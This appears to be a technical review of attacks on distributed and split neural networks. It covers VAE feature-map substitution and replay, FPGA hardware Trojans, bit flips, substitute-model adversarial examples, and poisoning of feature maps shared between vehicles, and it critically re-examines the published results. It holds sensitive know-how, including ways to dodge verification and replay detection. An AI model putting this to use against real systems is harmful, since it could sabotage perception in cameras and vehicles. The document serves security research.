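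A single misprint is unlikely, because the 2026 figures show the same plateau. They imply an accuracy of 47.9 percent at ν = 0.2 and 42.6 percent at a strength where the attack on layer 18 always succeeds. One guess that fits the numbers is that the altered maps replaced the originals for only about half of the test images. The untouched half would then contribute about 42 points of accuracy at any strength, and the honest copies of the other half would be right about 17 percent of the time, close to the 19 percent at layer 12.

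The accuracies for layer 16 also have two decimals, unlike the others, which suggests that they come from a different run. The 2025 paper labels the layer as the first convolution of VGG19's fourth block, but gives it the size of that block's output after pooling. Something may have gone wrong in the set-up for this layer. Neither paper explains the result, and it should not count as evidence that splitting at layer 16 is safer until somebody repeats the test.

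### How convincing are the false answers?

Substitution is bound to ruin accuracy, so confidence is the better test of the VAE. At VGG19's layer 20, the tail's average confidence was 88.5 percent for copies without substitution, 82.9 percent at ν = 0.2 and 98.8 percent at full strength. The toy network gives reason to expect this fall and rise, but its confidence only returns to its starting value at α = 1, whereas here it ends 10 points higher.

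The attacker's collection may explain the difference. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training pictures, so the 50,000 "intercepted" maps almost certainly came from VGG19's own training pictures. Networks tend to be more confident about pictures they trained on, and a VAE copies the maps it trained on better than new ones. The tail receives copies of test maps at α = 0 but may receive copies of training maps at α = 1. A real eavesdropper would intercept the maps of new pictures, so the average confidence would probably be below 98.8 percent.

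The six examples in the paper all have lower confidence than the 98.8 percent average. The attack made the network mistake a human for a keyboard with 34 percent confidence, a truck for a trout with 45 percent and a lizard for a couch with 42 percent. The other three wrong answers had between 71 and 96 percent. If the average is correct, at most about one answer in 40 can have a confidence below 50 percent, yet three of these six do. The paper describes the examples as covering different values of α, so the weak ones may come from lower attack strengths.

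Elsewhere, confidence reached 91 percent at AlexNet's layer 10, but most of the values at layer 3 were between 27 and 39 percent. Both papers say MobileNet's confidence was low at every strength, which would make the attack easier to notice, but most of the values Yousefi and Debroy list for its layer 40 are between 82 and 92 percent. MobileNet was nearly always wrong at that layer even with honest copies, so high confidence doesn't show that the VAE produced a realistic map.

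Yousefi and colleagues also measured how many maps the attacker needs. At VGG19's layer 20, confidence in the wrong answers rose with the number of maps up to about 2,000, and very little after that. A camera that sends one picture a second would supply 2,000 maps in 33 minutes, but a real attacker might have to listen for much longer because successive pictures from a fixed camera often show the same scene. The maps in the test came from varied photographs, about 20 per class if the sample was balanced.

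### Would replay do as well?

At α = 1 the attacker encodes a saved map, decodes it and sends the copy. If zₜ is a random draw, the decoder generates a map instead, which is also unrelated to the current picture. Neither paper reports the obvious control of skipping the VAE and sending the saved map itself.

Replay should reduce accuracy on CIFAR-100 to about 1 percent at all 12 split points, including VGG19's layer 16. The tail would be as confident as usual because it would be processing a genuine feature map. Replay would probably be more convincing than the VAE attack at MobileNet's layers and the early layers of the other two networks, where the VAE's copies are poor. It's also much simpler, because the VAE has to be trained. A saved 14 × 14 × 512 map takes up 0.4 megabytes at four bytes per number, while the VAE for that size has about 200 million weights, which need as much memory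 as 2,000 saved maps.

An attacker could replay a single saved map and make the server give the wrong answer for 99 percent of images in a class-balanced set. However, the server would then report the same class every time, and an operator would soon notice. Replaying a few hundred different maps would produce a normal-looking variety of answers.

One possible advantage of the VAE is that its output never exactly repeats an earlier map. A receiver that kept a record of past maps could catch a replayed map but not one decoded by the VAE. However, an attacker could also evade this check by adding a little noise to the saved map, and the lightest noise that Yousefi and Debroy tried at VGG19's layer 20 did not reduce accuracy. Authentication that covers both the map and its place in the sequence should stop either attack.

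Mixing could be useful if a partly altered map were harder to detect than a complete substitute, but the results at intermediate strengths suggest a poor trade-off. At VGG19's layer 20, ν = 0.2 leaves 42 percent of the answers correct and makes the network less confident than full strength does. To judge whether the VAE helps here, the researchers would need to compare it with a plain step from the current feature map towards the saved one. They did compare linear interpolation between codes with spherical interpolation, which follows an arc so that the mixture does not end up closer to the centre than either code. Linear interpolation gave a higher success rate at low strengths and more confidence at moderate ones, and both methods made the network misclassify nearly everything by α = 0.8. At α = 1 the methods are equivalent because both return zₜ.

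An attacker who can replace only some of the packets also produces a kind of mixture of the current map and a saved one. If the tail is linear, replacing a random fraction of the numbers with those from the saved map has the same effect, on average, as moving the whole map that fraction of the way towards the saved one. Replacing about half the numbers would therefore be enough to change the prediction if the network is equally sure of both images.

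## What can tampered hardware do to feature maps?

A hardware Trojan can change a feature map while the chip is computing it, but it is too small to hold a VAE with 200 million weights. The published designs therefore make simple changes, such as setting values to zero or reordering channels. Each Trojan has a trigger, which activates it, and a payload, which alters the values. Most research has focused on triggers, because testing would expose a chip that always produced wrong results.

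*SoWaF* (Odetola and Hasan, 2021) and *FeSHI* (Odetola, Khalid and colleagues, 2021) each describe an attack built on FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be reprogrammed after manufacture. Both attacks assume the attacker has neither the images nor the whole network. The papers give more thorough measurements of how often the triggers fire than of how the network's outputs change afterwards.

### Verification data as a leak

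Both papers consider a company that has trained a CNN and wants to run it on FPGAs. The company builds the first and last layers itself and pays an outside supplier to turn the middle layers into circuits. The supplier needs the weights of those layers but never receives any images or learns what the classes are. It delivers the circuits as a bitstream, the file that configures an FPGA, and a malicious addition to that file is very hard to find.

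The company also sends the supplier sample feature maps that enter the middle layers, along with the maps that should come out, so that both sides can check that the circuit computes the right numbers. The supplier can run the samples through its own design and record the map at every layer in between. The samples have no labels, but the supplier can use them to learn the usual range of the values, how often each value occurs and which positions change from image to image.

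A fairly small set of images is enough to estimate the limits of three standard deviations around the mean. When Odetola and colleagues calculated these limits from sets of 100, 200 and 500 images, the results differed from those for 1,000 images by at most 4.5 percent for MNIST and 3.6 percent for CIFAR-10.

The same research group had earlier recommended dividing the layers among suppliers as a defence, and SoWaF and FeSHI attack that divided design. *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan, 2019) described a supplier who had the whole network and 100 validation images. The supplier's Trojan fired when a value in the first dense layer fell between three and four standard deviations from the mean, which happened for 20 of 1,000 images. It then replaced the next image with a stored one. The researchers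 argued that a supplier with only a few layers could not tell whether such a Trojan worked.

The company could avoid the leak by testing the circuit on inputs that look nothing like real feature maps, since a correct circuit must agree with the software on any input. The 2019 paper suggests scaling the validation images at random, and the FeSHI paper suggests using sample maps unrelated to the real data. A supplier who chose a trigger from such samples would not know whether it would ever fire in use.

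### SoWaF: one monitored value

SoWaF's trigger monitors the value at one position in one channel. The supplier picks the position and channel, records the value for every sample, and chooses a range that it rarely falls in. When the value for a new image falls in that range, the payload puts the channels in the wrong order. In a convolution it rearranges the weights, roughly swapping the first half of the channels with the second, and in a pooling layer it rearranges the output.

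A payload that only reorders whole output channels performs the toy network's channel swap on a larger scale. A receiver would have to check each channel separately to detect it.

Odetola and Hasan put the Trojan into LeNet and into LeNet-3D, a version for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. In the first convolution, it fired on 5 to 9 of every 200 images. They call this rate the attack's effectiveness, but it is the rate of activations, not errors, and they report no accuracy for the images on which the Trojan fired. Even if every activation caused an error, overall accuracy would fall by only 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points. They tested the payload only on one small convolution, where shuffling the weights changed 72 percent of the output values by more than 95 percent. A change that large may well alter a network's answer, but the test did not include the later layers that would produce one.

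With the Trojan in LeNet's third convolution, the circuit used 162 memory blocks instead of 42, but 34 percent less logic and 41 percent fewer registers. Adding a Trojan doesn't remove a third of the original circuit, so the design software must have built the layer differently. The differences of 1 or 2 percent at other layers may therefore also come from the software rather than the Trojan.

### FeSHI: rare values and three scopes

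In FeSHI, the supplier selects a range more than three standard deviations from the mean of all the values in a layer. The trigger then compares new values with that range across the whole layer, in one channel or at one value. The table gives the results for LeNet's first convolution, which outputs a 6 × 24 × 24 map. Lookup tables are the small blocks from which an FPGA builds its logic.

| Scope | Values compared | Activations per 200 images | Extra lookup tables | Extra delay |
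|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 3,456 | 10 to 20 | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| One channel | 576 | 4 to 15 | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| One value | 1 | 0 to 5 | 5.3% | 2.4% |

Comparing 3,456 values causes more delay than comparing one but takes hardly any more logic, probably because the circuit reuses the same comparator.

In a second version, the Trojan holds five ranges and uses one for each image. A small circuit selects the range by scrambling a number taken from the input map. This is meant to defeat a tester who deliberately feeds in rare values. But the selection depends only on the input, so the same test map always gets the same range, and a map containing values from all five ranges would trigger the whole-layer version whichever range was in use.

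"Beyond three standard deviations" sounds rare, but a feature map contains a lot of values. In a Gaussian distribution, 0.27 percent of values lie that far from the mean, so a map of 3,456 values would have

3,456 × 0.0027 ≈ 9.3

of them on average. If the values were independent, only about one image in 11,000 would have none, and a trigger that accepted the whole region would fire on practically every image. To fire on 5 to 10 percent of images, the range must hold only 0.0015 to 0.003 percent of the values, or between 1/180 and 1/90 of the region beyond three standard deviations. FeSHI's procedure does allow for this. The supplier tries a narrow range on the samples and picks another if it fires more than 25 times. The three standard deviations only determine where the search begins.

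### Are feature maps Gaussian?

Odetola and colleagues argue that feature maps must follow a Gaussian distribution. They note that training commonly starts from Gaussian random weights, treat images and incoming feature maps as Gaussian too, and cite Cramér's theorem to claim that convolving the weights with these inputs gives a Gaussian result.

The theorem doesn't support this claim. It only shows that if the sum of two independent random quantities is Gaussian, then each of them is Gaussian. A convolution multiplies inputs by weights before adding the results, and the product of two independent Gaussians is not Gaussian. If both have mean 0 and variance 1, about 2 percent of the products lie beyond three standard deviations, about seven times the share for a Gaussian. In a trained network, the weights are also fixed numbers that training has moved away from their random initial values.

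The central limit theorem gives better but limited support. A sum of many roughly independent terms is approximately Gaussian, whatever the distribution of each term, but a filter in LeNet's first layer adds only 25 products, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent. The approximation is also least accurate far from the mean, where the trigger operates.

ReLU makes the problem worse. If the values before it are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the values after it have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. Three standard deviations below that mean is −1.35, which a ReLU can't output, and three above is 2.15, which 1.6 percent of the values exceed. A 3,456-value map would have about 54 values outside these limits instead of nine. FeSHI's limits for LeNet's first convolution were −440.9 and 450.3, so the trigger reads that layer's values before any ReLU.

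A single Gaussian for the whole layer also doesn't fit the measured activations. If the monitored value followed that distribution, the trigger would fire at most 0.5 times per 200 images on average, and about one set in 4,000 would have five activations. The poor fit is probably because MNIST images have black borders, so values near the edge of the map hardly change, while those in the middle vary with every digit.

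None of this prevents the attack, because the supplier can count how often each range occurs in the samples, as the supplier in SoWaF does. The weak argument matters only if the supplier relies on the formula. In a Gaussian, moving the limit outwards by 4.5 percent, the largest error Odetola and colleagues found, reduces the share of values beyond it by about a third.

### What happens after FeSHI fires

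FeSHI's payload sets randomly chosen values to zero across all channels. For LeNet on MNIST, Odetola and colleagues measured how many zeros this takes:

| Loss of accuracy | Values set to zero, first convolution | Values set to zero, second convolution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 38% |
| 50% | 67% | 63% |
| 90% | 92% | 88% |

The payload has the same effect as heavy packet loss, and LeNet tolerates a good deal of it. In the hardware tests, however, the researchers zeroed 90 percent of the values. At that setting, the network should misclassify nearly every image that sets off the Trojan, so a trigger that fires on 5 to 10 percent of images would lower overall accuracy by roughly 4 to 9 points. The single-value trigger would lower it by at most about 2 points. These estimates combine two separate sets of results, because the paper does not give the network's accuracy with a Trojan firing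 at its normal rate.

They also suggest that the payload is hard to notice, because a map's range, mean and standard deviation stay similar when half its values become zero. If the values are centred on zero, however, the standard deviation should fall by 29 percent, and half of the map would be exactly zero. Zeroing 90 percent of the values should reduce the standard deviation by 68 percent.

Replaying a stored sample map would probably work better. The supplier already has real maps, and the map from LeNet's second convolution has only 1,024 values, about a kilobyte at one byte each. Neither paper tries this, although the 2019 Trojan did much the same with pictures.

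Both designs have a more basic problem, which is that a single activation during verification would reveal the Trojan, because the company knows the correct output for each sample. If the trigger fires on 5 percent of images, the chance that it doesn't fire on any of 100 fresh samples is 0.6 percent. At 2.5 percent, SoWaF's lowest rate, the chance is 8 percent. The supplier can pick a range that none of its own samples reaches, but the company may test with samples it has withheld from the supplier. To have a 90 percent chance of passing 100 fresh samples, the Trojan could fire on only about one image in 950, which would hardly affect accuracy.

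The papers focus more on hardware overhead. The FeSHI abstract gives "up to 2%" more lookup tables and less than 1% overall, but the paper's tables show increases of up to 6.8% in lookup tables and 7.1% in delay. With one version of the Trojan in the last tested layer of LeNet-3D, the design has exactly as many lookup tables and registers as the clean one. A working comparison circuit must use some logic, so either the design software removed the Trojan or somebody copied the clean figures. It is also unclear how much the overhead matters, since the company has no clean design to compare with the one it receives from the supplier.

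### Earlier Trojans

Other designs give the attacker more information or a better position. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) assumes that the attacker is a chip manufacturer or circuit supplier who knows the architecture and every weight but has none of the training or test data. The attacker picks one trigger image, runs it through the network in software, and uses the tail's gradients to find a few values in one layer that change the answer when altered. The Trojan alters those values only when the layer receives the numbers that the trigger image produces.

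In simulations on MNIST, altering an average of about two of the 5,880 values in the fifth layer (0.03 percent) was enough, whereas FeSHI had to erase thousands. This is partly because the attacker can use the weights to work out which values matter and in which direction to push them, and partly because a ReLU layer sets no upper limit on its values, so each change can be large. To force a chosen class, the attack had to alter about five values in a network with ReLU, but about 89 in one whose activation function keeps every value between −1 and 1.

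*Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) places the Trojan in the memory controller, the circuit that moves data between an accelerator and its external memory. The attacker knows nothing about the model, but all data the accelerator stores off-chip passes through the Trojan, including the camera's images. The traffic shows where each layer ends, because writes cluster near that point. Dense layers read far more than they write, so a sudden drop in the read-to-write ratio means the network has finished and the next data will be a new image.

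The trigger is a picture of a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. The Trojan compares blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and when enough of them look alike, it starts setting random feature values to zero as the accelerator writes them to memory. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning*, tested the Trojan on 1.28 million ordinary ImageNet photographs. It activated by mistake on about one in 5,000, and on none when it checked two reference patterns.

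In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, zeroing 30 percent of the data in the convolutional layers cut ResNet-34's accuracy by 95 percent of its original value. Under FeSHI, LeNet lost only 10 percent at a similar share. The networks differ, but the gap is probably mainly because FeSHI damages one map per image, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe errors in every convolutional layer, and ResNet-34 has more than thirty.

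The payload circuit for zeroing takes up 26 square micrometres. Hu and colleagues also considered storing a replacement image of 224 × 224 pixels, which would need about 85,000 square micrometres, roughly a hundred times the area of the whole zeroing Trojan. Storing a large feature map would take a similar area, so replay suits a small network like LeNet much better than VGG19.

Mohammed, Odetola and Hasan (2020), in *How Secure is Distributed Convolutional Neural Network on IoT Edge Devices?*, needed no extra circuit at all. Their attacker owns a device in the middle of a chain and alters the weights of its layer, so that the device computes a wrong map. They ran LeNet and AlexNet on Raspberry Pi computers. The table gives the range of accuracy across the layers, in percent:

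| Change to one layer's weights | LeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all by 0.6 | 97.9 to 100 | 84.8 to 99.8 |
| Swap the largest and smallest in each channel | 50.3 to 100 | 10.9 to 100 |
| Reverse all signs | 0 to 31.3 | 0 to 36.8 |
| Replace with random weights, same mean and spread | 2.4 to 12.6 | 9.0 to 16.0 |

Scaling has little effect because it mostly scales all the class scores together. Reversing the signs in the last layer gives zero accuracy because it reverses the ranking of the classes, roughly as Asif and colleagues' polarity switch did. The AlexNet figures can't be ordinary ImageNet accuracies, because AlexNet does not reach 100 percent and random weights should give about 0.1 percent on 1,000 classes. Mohammed and colleagues may have used about ten classes and counted only images that the intact network classified correctly.

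The designs differ most in what the attacker must have:

| Design | Attacker's position | What the attacker must have |
|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | Chip manufacturer or circuit supplier | The architecture, all the weights and a way to show the chosen image |
| Zhao and colleagues | Supplier of the memory controller | The memory traffic, including images, and a way to show the fractal |
| Mohammed and colleagues | Owner of one device in a chain | That device's weights |
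| SoWaF and FeSHI | Supplier of the middle layers | Those layers' weights and the sample maps |

### Faults instead of hidden circuits

An attacker can also disturb a chip that has no Trojan. In a rowhammer attack, for example, a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in the neighbouring rows. *RAPID-DNN* found that flips in the high bits do the most damage. The amount of damage depends on the number format. If a chip stores values as signed 8-bit integers, flipping the top bit turns 3 into −125. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would be far larger than every other value in the map.

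Most attacks of this kind target weights. According to Hu and colleagues, an attacker who wants to cause misclassification with a few bit flips has to know the weights, the architecture, the accelerator and how it arranges data in memory. Flipping random high bits in a feature map would require less knowledge of the model but much better timing, because a feature map may exist for less than a millisecond, while a flipped weight stays wrong until the system reloads it. Researchers have also flipped bits in feature maps during training so that the finished network responds to a hidden trigger, but that attacker has to interfere well before deployment.

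### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer prototypes run on real boards and give clearer evidence. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes a Trojan in a spiking network, whose neurons send pulses instead of ordinary numbers. The network recognised the four suits of playing cards with 85 percent accuracy. When the trigger appeared in the input, the Trojan drove one first-layer neuron to saturation. One of the four output neurons then fired excessively, and another fired far less. The Trojan added one milliwatt of power consumption and 62 lookup tables to a design with 44,704.

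Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026), in *FINN-Tro*, attacked FINN, an open-source compiler that turns trained networks into FPGA designs. Their attacker tampers with the compiler and needs neither the data nor the trained model. Whenever someone compiles a network, the altered compiler adds a Trojan to the last layer, where it changes the class scores just before the chip picks the highest. The trigger is a counter. In the tests it activated the payload either on every fifth image or on all images from the fifth onwards. The network classified CIFAR-10 photographs, with 84.19 percent accuracy when clean:

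| Payload | Accuracy, every fifth image altered | Accuracy, all altered from the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Add 255 to the score of class 3 | 69.80% | 10.00% |
| Swap the scores of two classes | 81.38% | 68.97% |
| Subtract 255 from the score of class 3 | 83.29% | 78.84% |

Adding 255 makes the network predict class 3 every time, which is correct for one image in ten. If the Trojan does this to one image in five and leaves the rest alone, the expected accuracy is 0.8 × 84.19 + 0.2 × 10, or 69.4 percent, very close to the measured value. Unlike SoWaF and FeSHI, this experiment measures how the Trojan affects the network's predictions at a known activation rate.

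The attack requires access to the last layer, so a supplier who builds only the middle layers could not use it. But that supplier could use the same kind of trigger, and withholding realistic sample maps would not protect against it, because the trigger is a counter and doesn't depend on the data.

FINN's check doesn't detect the Trojan because it runs a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the counter never reaches five. An ordinary accuracy test on the finished board would expose the versions in the table. But an attacker could choose a number larger than five, as Ahmed and colleagues point out. At the clean board's rate of 1,995 images per second, a 32-bit counter could delay the attack for almost 25 days of continuous use.

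## How much does partial knowledge of the model add?

Most of the attackers described so far have neither the correct label nor gradients through the tail. Tests of better-informed attackers suggest that the label is easier to replace, because an attacker with a working copy of the model can use its prediction instead. Gradients are much harder to do without when the change to the feature map has to be small.

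### One pixel pattern from the head alone

Suppose an attacker copies the network's head from a camera but knows nothing about the tail on the server and never sees its outputs. Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues (2024), in *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning*, tested whether this attacker could compute a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes that fools the network on almost any picture. The attacker can prepare the pattern in advance, without the labels of the pictures it will be applied to. The pattern is added to the picture before the head runs, so this is an attack on pixels rather than feature maps.

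The simpler version looks for the pattern δ that minimises the average, over the attacker's sample pictures, of

cos(head(x + δ), head(x)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Cosine similarity is 1 when two feature maps point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. Because it ignores overall size, it is a more sensible target than the norm that Esposito and colleagues increased.

The other version aims for a particular class, such as "brain coral". The attacker collects 50 pictures of that class and 1,000 of other things, then trains small classifiers on the head's feature maps to tell the two groups apart. The attacker uses the gradients of these classifiers in place of the tail's gradients.

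Rossolini and colleagues tested both versions on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with heads of four different depths. In the table, "other network" is the best result for a pattern computed on a complete network of a different design, and "white-box" is the result for a pattern computed on the victim itself. All figures are percentages.

| Victim | First quarter | Half | Three quarters | All but the classifier | Other network | White-box |
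|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy left, any wrong answer** | | | | | | |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 0.7 |
| ResNet50 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 0.7 |
| VGG16 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 0.4 |
| Wide-ResNet101 | 21.0 | 10.3 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 20.0 | 1.8 |
| **Pictures classified as brain coral** | | | | | | |
| MobileNetV2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 67.7 | 34.4 | 97.9 |
| ResNet50 | 0.1 | 10.3 | 38.6 | 90.2 | 59.9 | 94.3 |
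| VGG16 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 44.6 | 80.4 | 66.1 | 96.9 |
| Wide-ResNet101 | 0.2 | 7.8 | 40.9 | 74.5 | 36.8 | 89.2 |

For three of the four networks, an attacker who knew only the first quarter of the model could ruin accuracy about as thoroughly as one who knew all of it. Patterns from other networks are harder to compare because a different algorithm produced them, which may explain part of the gap.

Rossolini and colleagues also tested random noise, a control missing from StAIn, though they did so on vision transformers, which are built differently from CNNs. Random noise with the same pixel limit left the two transformers with 71.6 and 76.1 percent accuracy. Patterns computed from their earliest layers reduced accuracy to between 37 and 57 percent, so knowing the weights of those layers did help the attacker.

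Causing a particular wrong answer was much harder. Early layers don't separate the classes well, and the tail often assigned a different class to a pattern that the small classifiers had labeled coral. Many pictures ended up in the same wrong class, which an operator might notice.

A feature-map attacker with the same knowledge would not have this problem. They could run one of their 50 coral photographs through the head and send the result in place of the real feature map. If the network classifies that photograph correctly, the tail will output "brain coral" every time, at any split point. The 0.1 percent for ResNet50 therefore reflects the effect of not knowing the tail only for an attacker who is limited to small pixel changes.

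The sample images in these experiments came from the same dataset as the test images, which probably helped the attack. When Rossolini and colleagues took the non-target images from CIFAR-10 instead, accuracy under attack rose by at most about 9 points, but the attack still worked.

### A substitute trained on intercepted features

An attacker without the head's weights can try to build a copy of the network. *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning* (Rossolini, Brau and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker can submit their own pictures and intercept the feature map for each one. The attacker trains a substitute network on these pairs, computes adversarial images on it, and submits those images to the real system. This is also a pixel attack, since the attacker uses the intercepted maps only to improve the substitute.

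The link carries each map as one long list of numbers, so the attacker first has to work out its shape. Neighboring values in a row of the map tend to rise and fall together from picture to picture, and this pattern repeats with every row, so the spacing of the repeats gives the width. If a list of 100,352 numbers has a width of 14 and the pictures are square, the height is also 14 and there are 100,352 / (14 × 14) = 512 channels. With 512 intercepted maps, the method found the correct width in every case the researchers tried.

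The attacker then takes a standard network, here VGG16, and adds layers so that its head outputs maps of the right shape. Training minimises

½‖head′(x) − head(x)‖² + ½D(x)

where head′ is the substitute's head and D(x) measures how far the two networks' final answers differ. An attacker who can't see the victim's answers can use the true labels instead, which they know because they chose the pictures.

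In the 2025 preprint *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning*, the researchers trained a substitute model on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps while keeping the total change within a limit, ε. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, the resulting images fooled a separate ResNet56 in 96 percent of cases, compared with 61 percent for images made using a substitute trained without feature maps. According to the caption for these tests, the attacker also saw the victim's output scores.

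Another test separates the value of the maps from that of the scores. It used an attack called GFCS, which starts from the substitute's gradients and refines the image with up to 100 queries to the victim. At a small limit on the change, the success rate on ResNet56 was:

| Information used to train the substitute | Without feature maps | With feature maps |
|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 40.2% | 82.6% |
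| The victim's output scores | 43.5% | 84.8% |

These rates are all multiples of 1/92, so the test probably used about 92 pictures, which would give each rate a standard error of 4 or 5 points. The gain of about 40 points from the feature maps is far too large to be chance, but the gain of 2 or 3 points from the scores could be. GFCS still needs the victim model's outputs during the attack, so an attacker who can only eavesdrop on the link from camera to server could not use it.

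The benefit generally grew with the depth of the split. The next table gives the success of PGD at 8/255 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with both networks split after the same block:

| Victim | No feature maps | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 62% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| VGG16 | 69% | 86% | 90% | 94% |
| MobileNetV2 | 74% | 73% | 85% | 88% |

Reconstructing the input image gets harder when the network is split at a later layer, but training a substitute seems to get easier, probably because the attacker has fewer of the victim model's layers left to guess. A late split therefore protects the privacy of inputs better than it protects against this attack.

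The attacker does not know the depth of the victim's split and must guess it. When the victim's split was late and the substitute's was very early, training the substitute on feature maps made the attack less successful than training it without them. But the attacker can detect a bad guess by checking how well the substitute classifies ordinary pictures, because the substitutes that did this best also produced the most successful attacks.

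The substitute's tail accepts maps in nearly the same format as the victim's, so an attacker on the link could use the substitute tail's gradients to alter intercepted maps directly, without seeing the pictures. Rossolini and colleagues didn't try this, but connected-vehicle researchers have tested a similar attack.

### Vehicles that share feature maps

In cooperative perception, each vehicle converts its sensor readings into a feature map and broadcasts it. The receiver combines these maps with its own to detect objects, including some that it can't see itself. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied a dishonest vehicle that changes each number in its outgoing map by at most 0.1. The attacker has its own sensor readings but not the receiver's. In the strongest version of the attack, it also knows all the model's weights.

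It doesn't know which objects are really there, so it runs the model on the unaltered maps and treats the resulting detections as correct. For each object that the model detected with more than 30 percent confidence, it minimises

−log(1 − s) · IoU

where s is the score that the object's original class receives after the attack, and IoU is the overlap between the new and original boxes, from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the object's score drops or its box moves away. A second term creates false objects in empty places.

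The attacker did not need true labels and used the model's predictions instead. With two vehicles, this lowered average precision (AP), a measure of detection quality from 0 to 100, from 82.2 to 7.6. When Tu and colleagues instead reversed the ordinary training loss, which uses the true objects, AP fell only to 20.8. The two losses also differ in form, so this does not show that predictions are better than true labels, but they were clearly good enough for an effective attack.

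Doing without the weights was much more costly. Tu and colleagues trained substitutes with the victim's architecture and training data, and tested them on the vehicles and on a second system that detects objects on a table from several viewpoints:

| What the attacker used | AP, vehicles | AP, table-top objects |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.2 | 66.3 |
| A substitute, without intercepted maps | 81.3 | 66.2 |
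| A substitute matched to intercepted maps | 72.5 | 42.6 |
| The victim's weights | 7.6 | Below 1 |

The plain substitute failed because two networks with the same design can store the same information in different channels. A disturbance computed for one network then alters the wrong channels in the other. Pixel attacks avoid this problem because every network takes red, green and blue values in an agreed format.

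Tu and colleagues trained a third network to distinguish the victim's maps from the substitute's, and trained the substitute to fool it, so that the two formats would align. This training requires intercepted maps but not the pictures or sensor readings that produced them, so an eavesdropper like the one in AdVAR-DNN could collect the necessary data. The attack achieved about 13 percent of the white-box damage for vehicles and 36 percent for table-top objects. A real eavesdropper would probably do worse without the victim's architecture and training data.

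Random noise within the same limit of 0.1 had no effect on detection, so a disturbance of this size is not enough by itself to break the system. This fits the linear model's prediction that a small disturbance must be in the right direction to have an effect.

Adding honest vehicles weakened the attack. AP under the white-box attack was 52.3 with one attacker among four vehicles and 76.2 with one among six. Honest vehicles should also limit the effect of a replayed map, because the receiver still has its own map and theirs, whereas the tail in a simple chain has only the map that the attacker sends.

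### Moving the gradients offline

Later vehicle attacks do the heavy computation in advance. HetPoison, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, trains a network that can then generate a disturbance in a single pass, taking about two milliseconds. During the attack it uses only the broadcast feature maps. Its limit on the change to each number scales with the receiver's own feature values, which avoids the problem of an ε without units.

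HetPoison, which uses no gradients, reduced AP (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.899 to 0.063 on the STAMP system. A 500-step white-box gradient search, which had the victim's weights and the true labels, reduced it only to 0.136. The search's gradient was zero for more than 99 percent of the values in the feature map, so it mostly changed the few locations tied directly to known objects, and the victim still detected those objects from neighbouring locations. With a poorly chosen step size, a shorter search did less damage than random noise. White-box results are therefore not always an upper limit on the damage an attack can do.

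HetPoison also learned from labelled driving data and from a system of the same family as the victim's, so the attacker still used labels and gradients, but at an earlier stage. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that the attack also works on families it did not learn from.

*Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) confirms that transfer between different designs is difficult. The group's earlier white-box attack, which changed only the parts of the scene that the receiver could not see for itself, transferred poorly to victims with a different backbone (the main part of the network). The new version trains on several substitute models, none of them the victim, to find disturbances that work on many designs. Two existing defences accepted the altered maps nearly every time, but this does not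 measure how much the attack harmed detection.

Some attacks avoid the problem of differing feature formats. The attack in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) relies on a shifted vehicle position rather than the features of one network, so it transfers between backbones.

### Rewriting a picture in transit

In semantic communication, a sender compresses an image into a learned code, and the receiver's decoder rebuilds the image from it. Xi and Zhu (2025), in *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication*, assume that every device uses the same public encoder and decoder, as phones do with standard video formats. An attacker between the sender and receiver can then rewrite the code using a text prompt, such as "A photo of a tiger", instead of a label.

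The diffusion-based re-encoding attack adds noise to the intercepted code. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then cleans the code while following the prompt. The attacker sends the result to the receiver, who sees a tiger.

A second attack needs no image generator. It decodes the intercepted code into a picture and uses CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a common space, to measure how well the picture matches the prompt. It then follows the gradient back through the decoder and adjusts the code:

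z ← z − η∇(1 − cos(e_x, e_t))

Here z is the code, η is the step size, and e_x and e_t are CLIP's representations of the picture and the prompt. Xi and Zhu call this attack "model-agnostic", but the attacker needs the receiver's decoder and gradients through it.

The evidence consists of example pictures. Xi and Zhu report no success rates and no measurements to support the claim that the altered codes keep normal statistics. All four test systems represent a picture with entries from a fixed codebook, and Xi and Zhu do not explain how small gradient steps lead to valid entries.

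An attacker could also show the receiver a tiger more easily by running a photograph of one through the public encoder and sending its code. The diffusion model would be worth the trouble if it preserved the rest of the original scene, but the paper does not measure this.

### What each kind of knowledge bought

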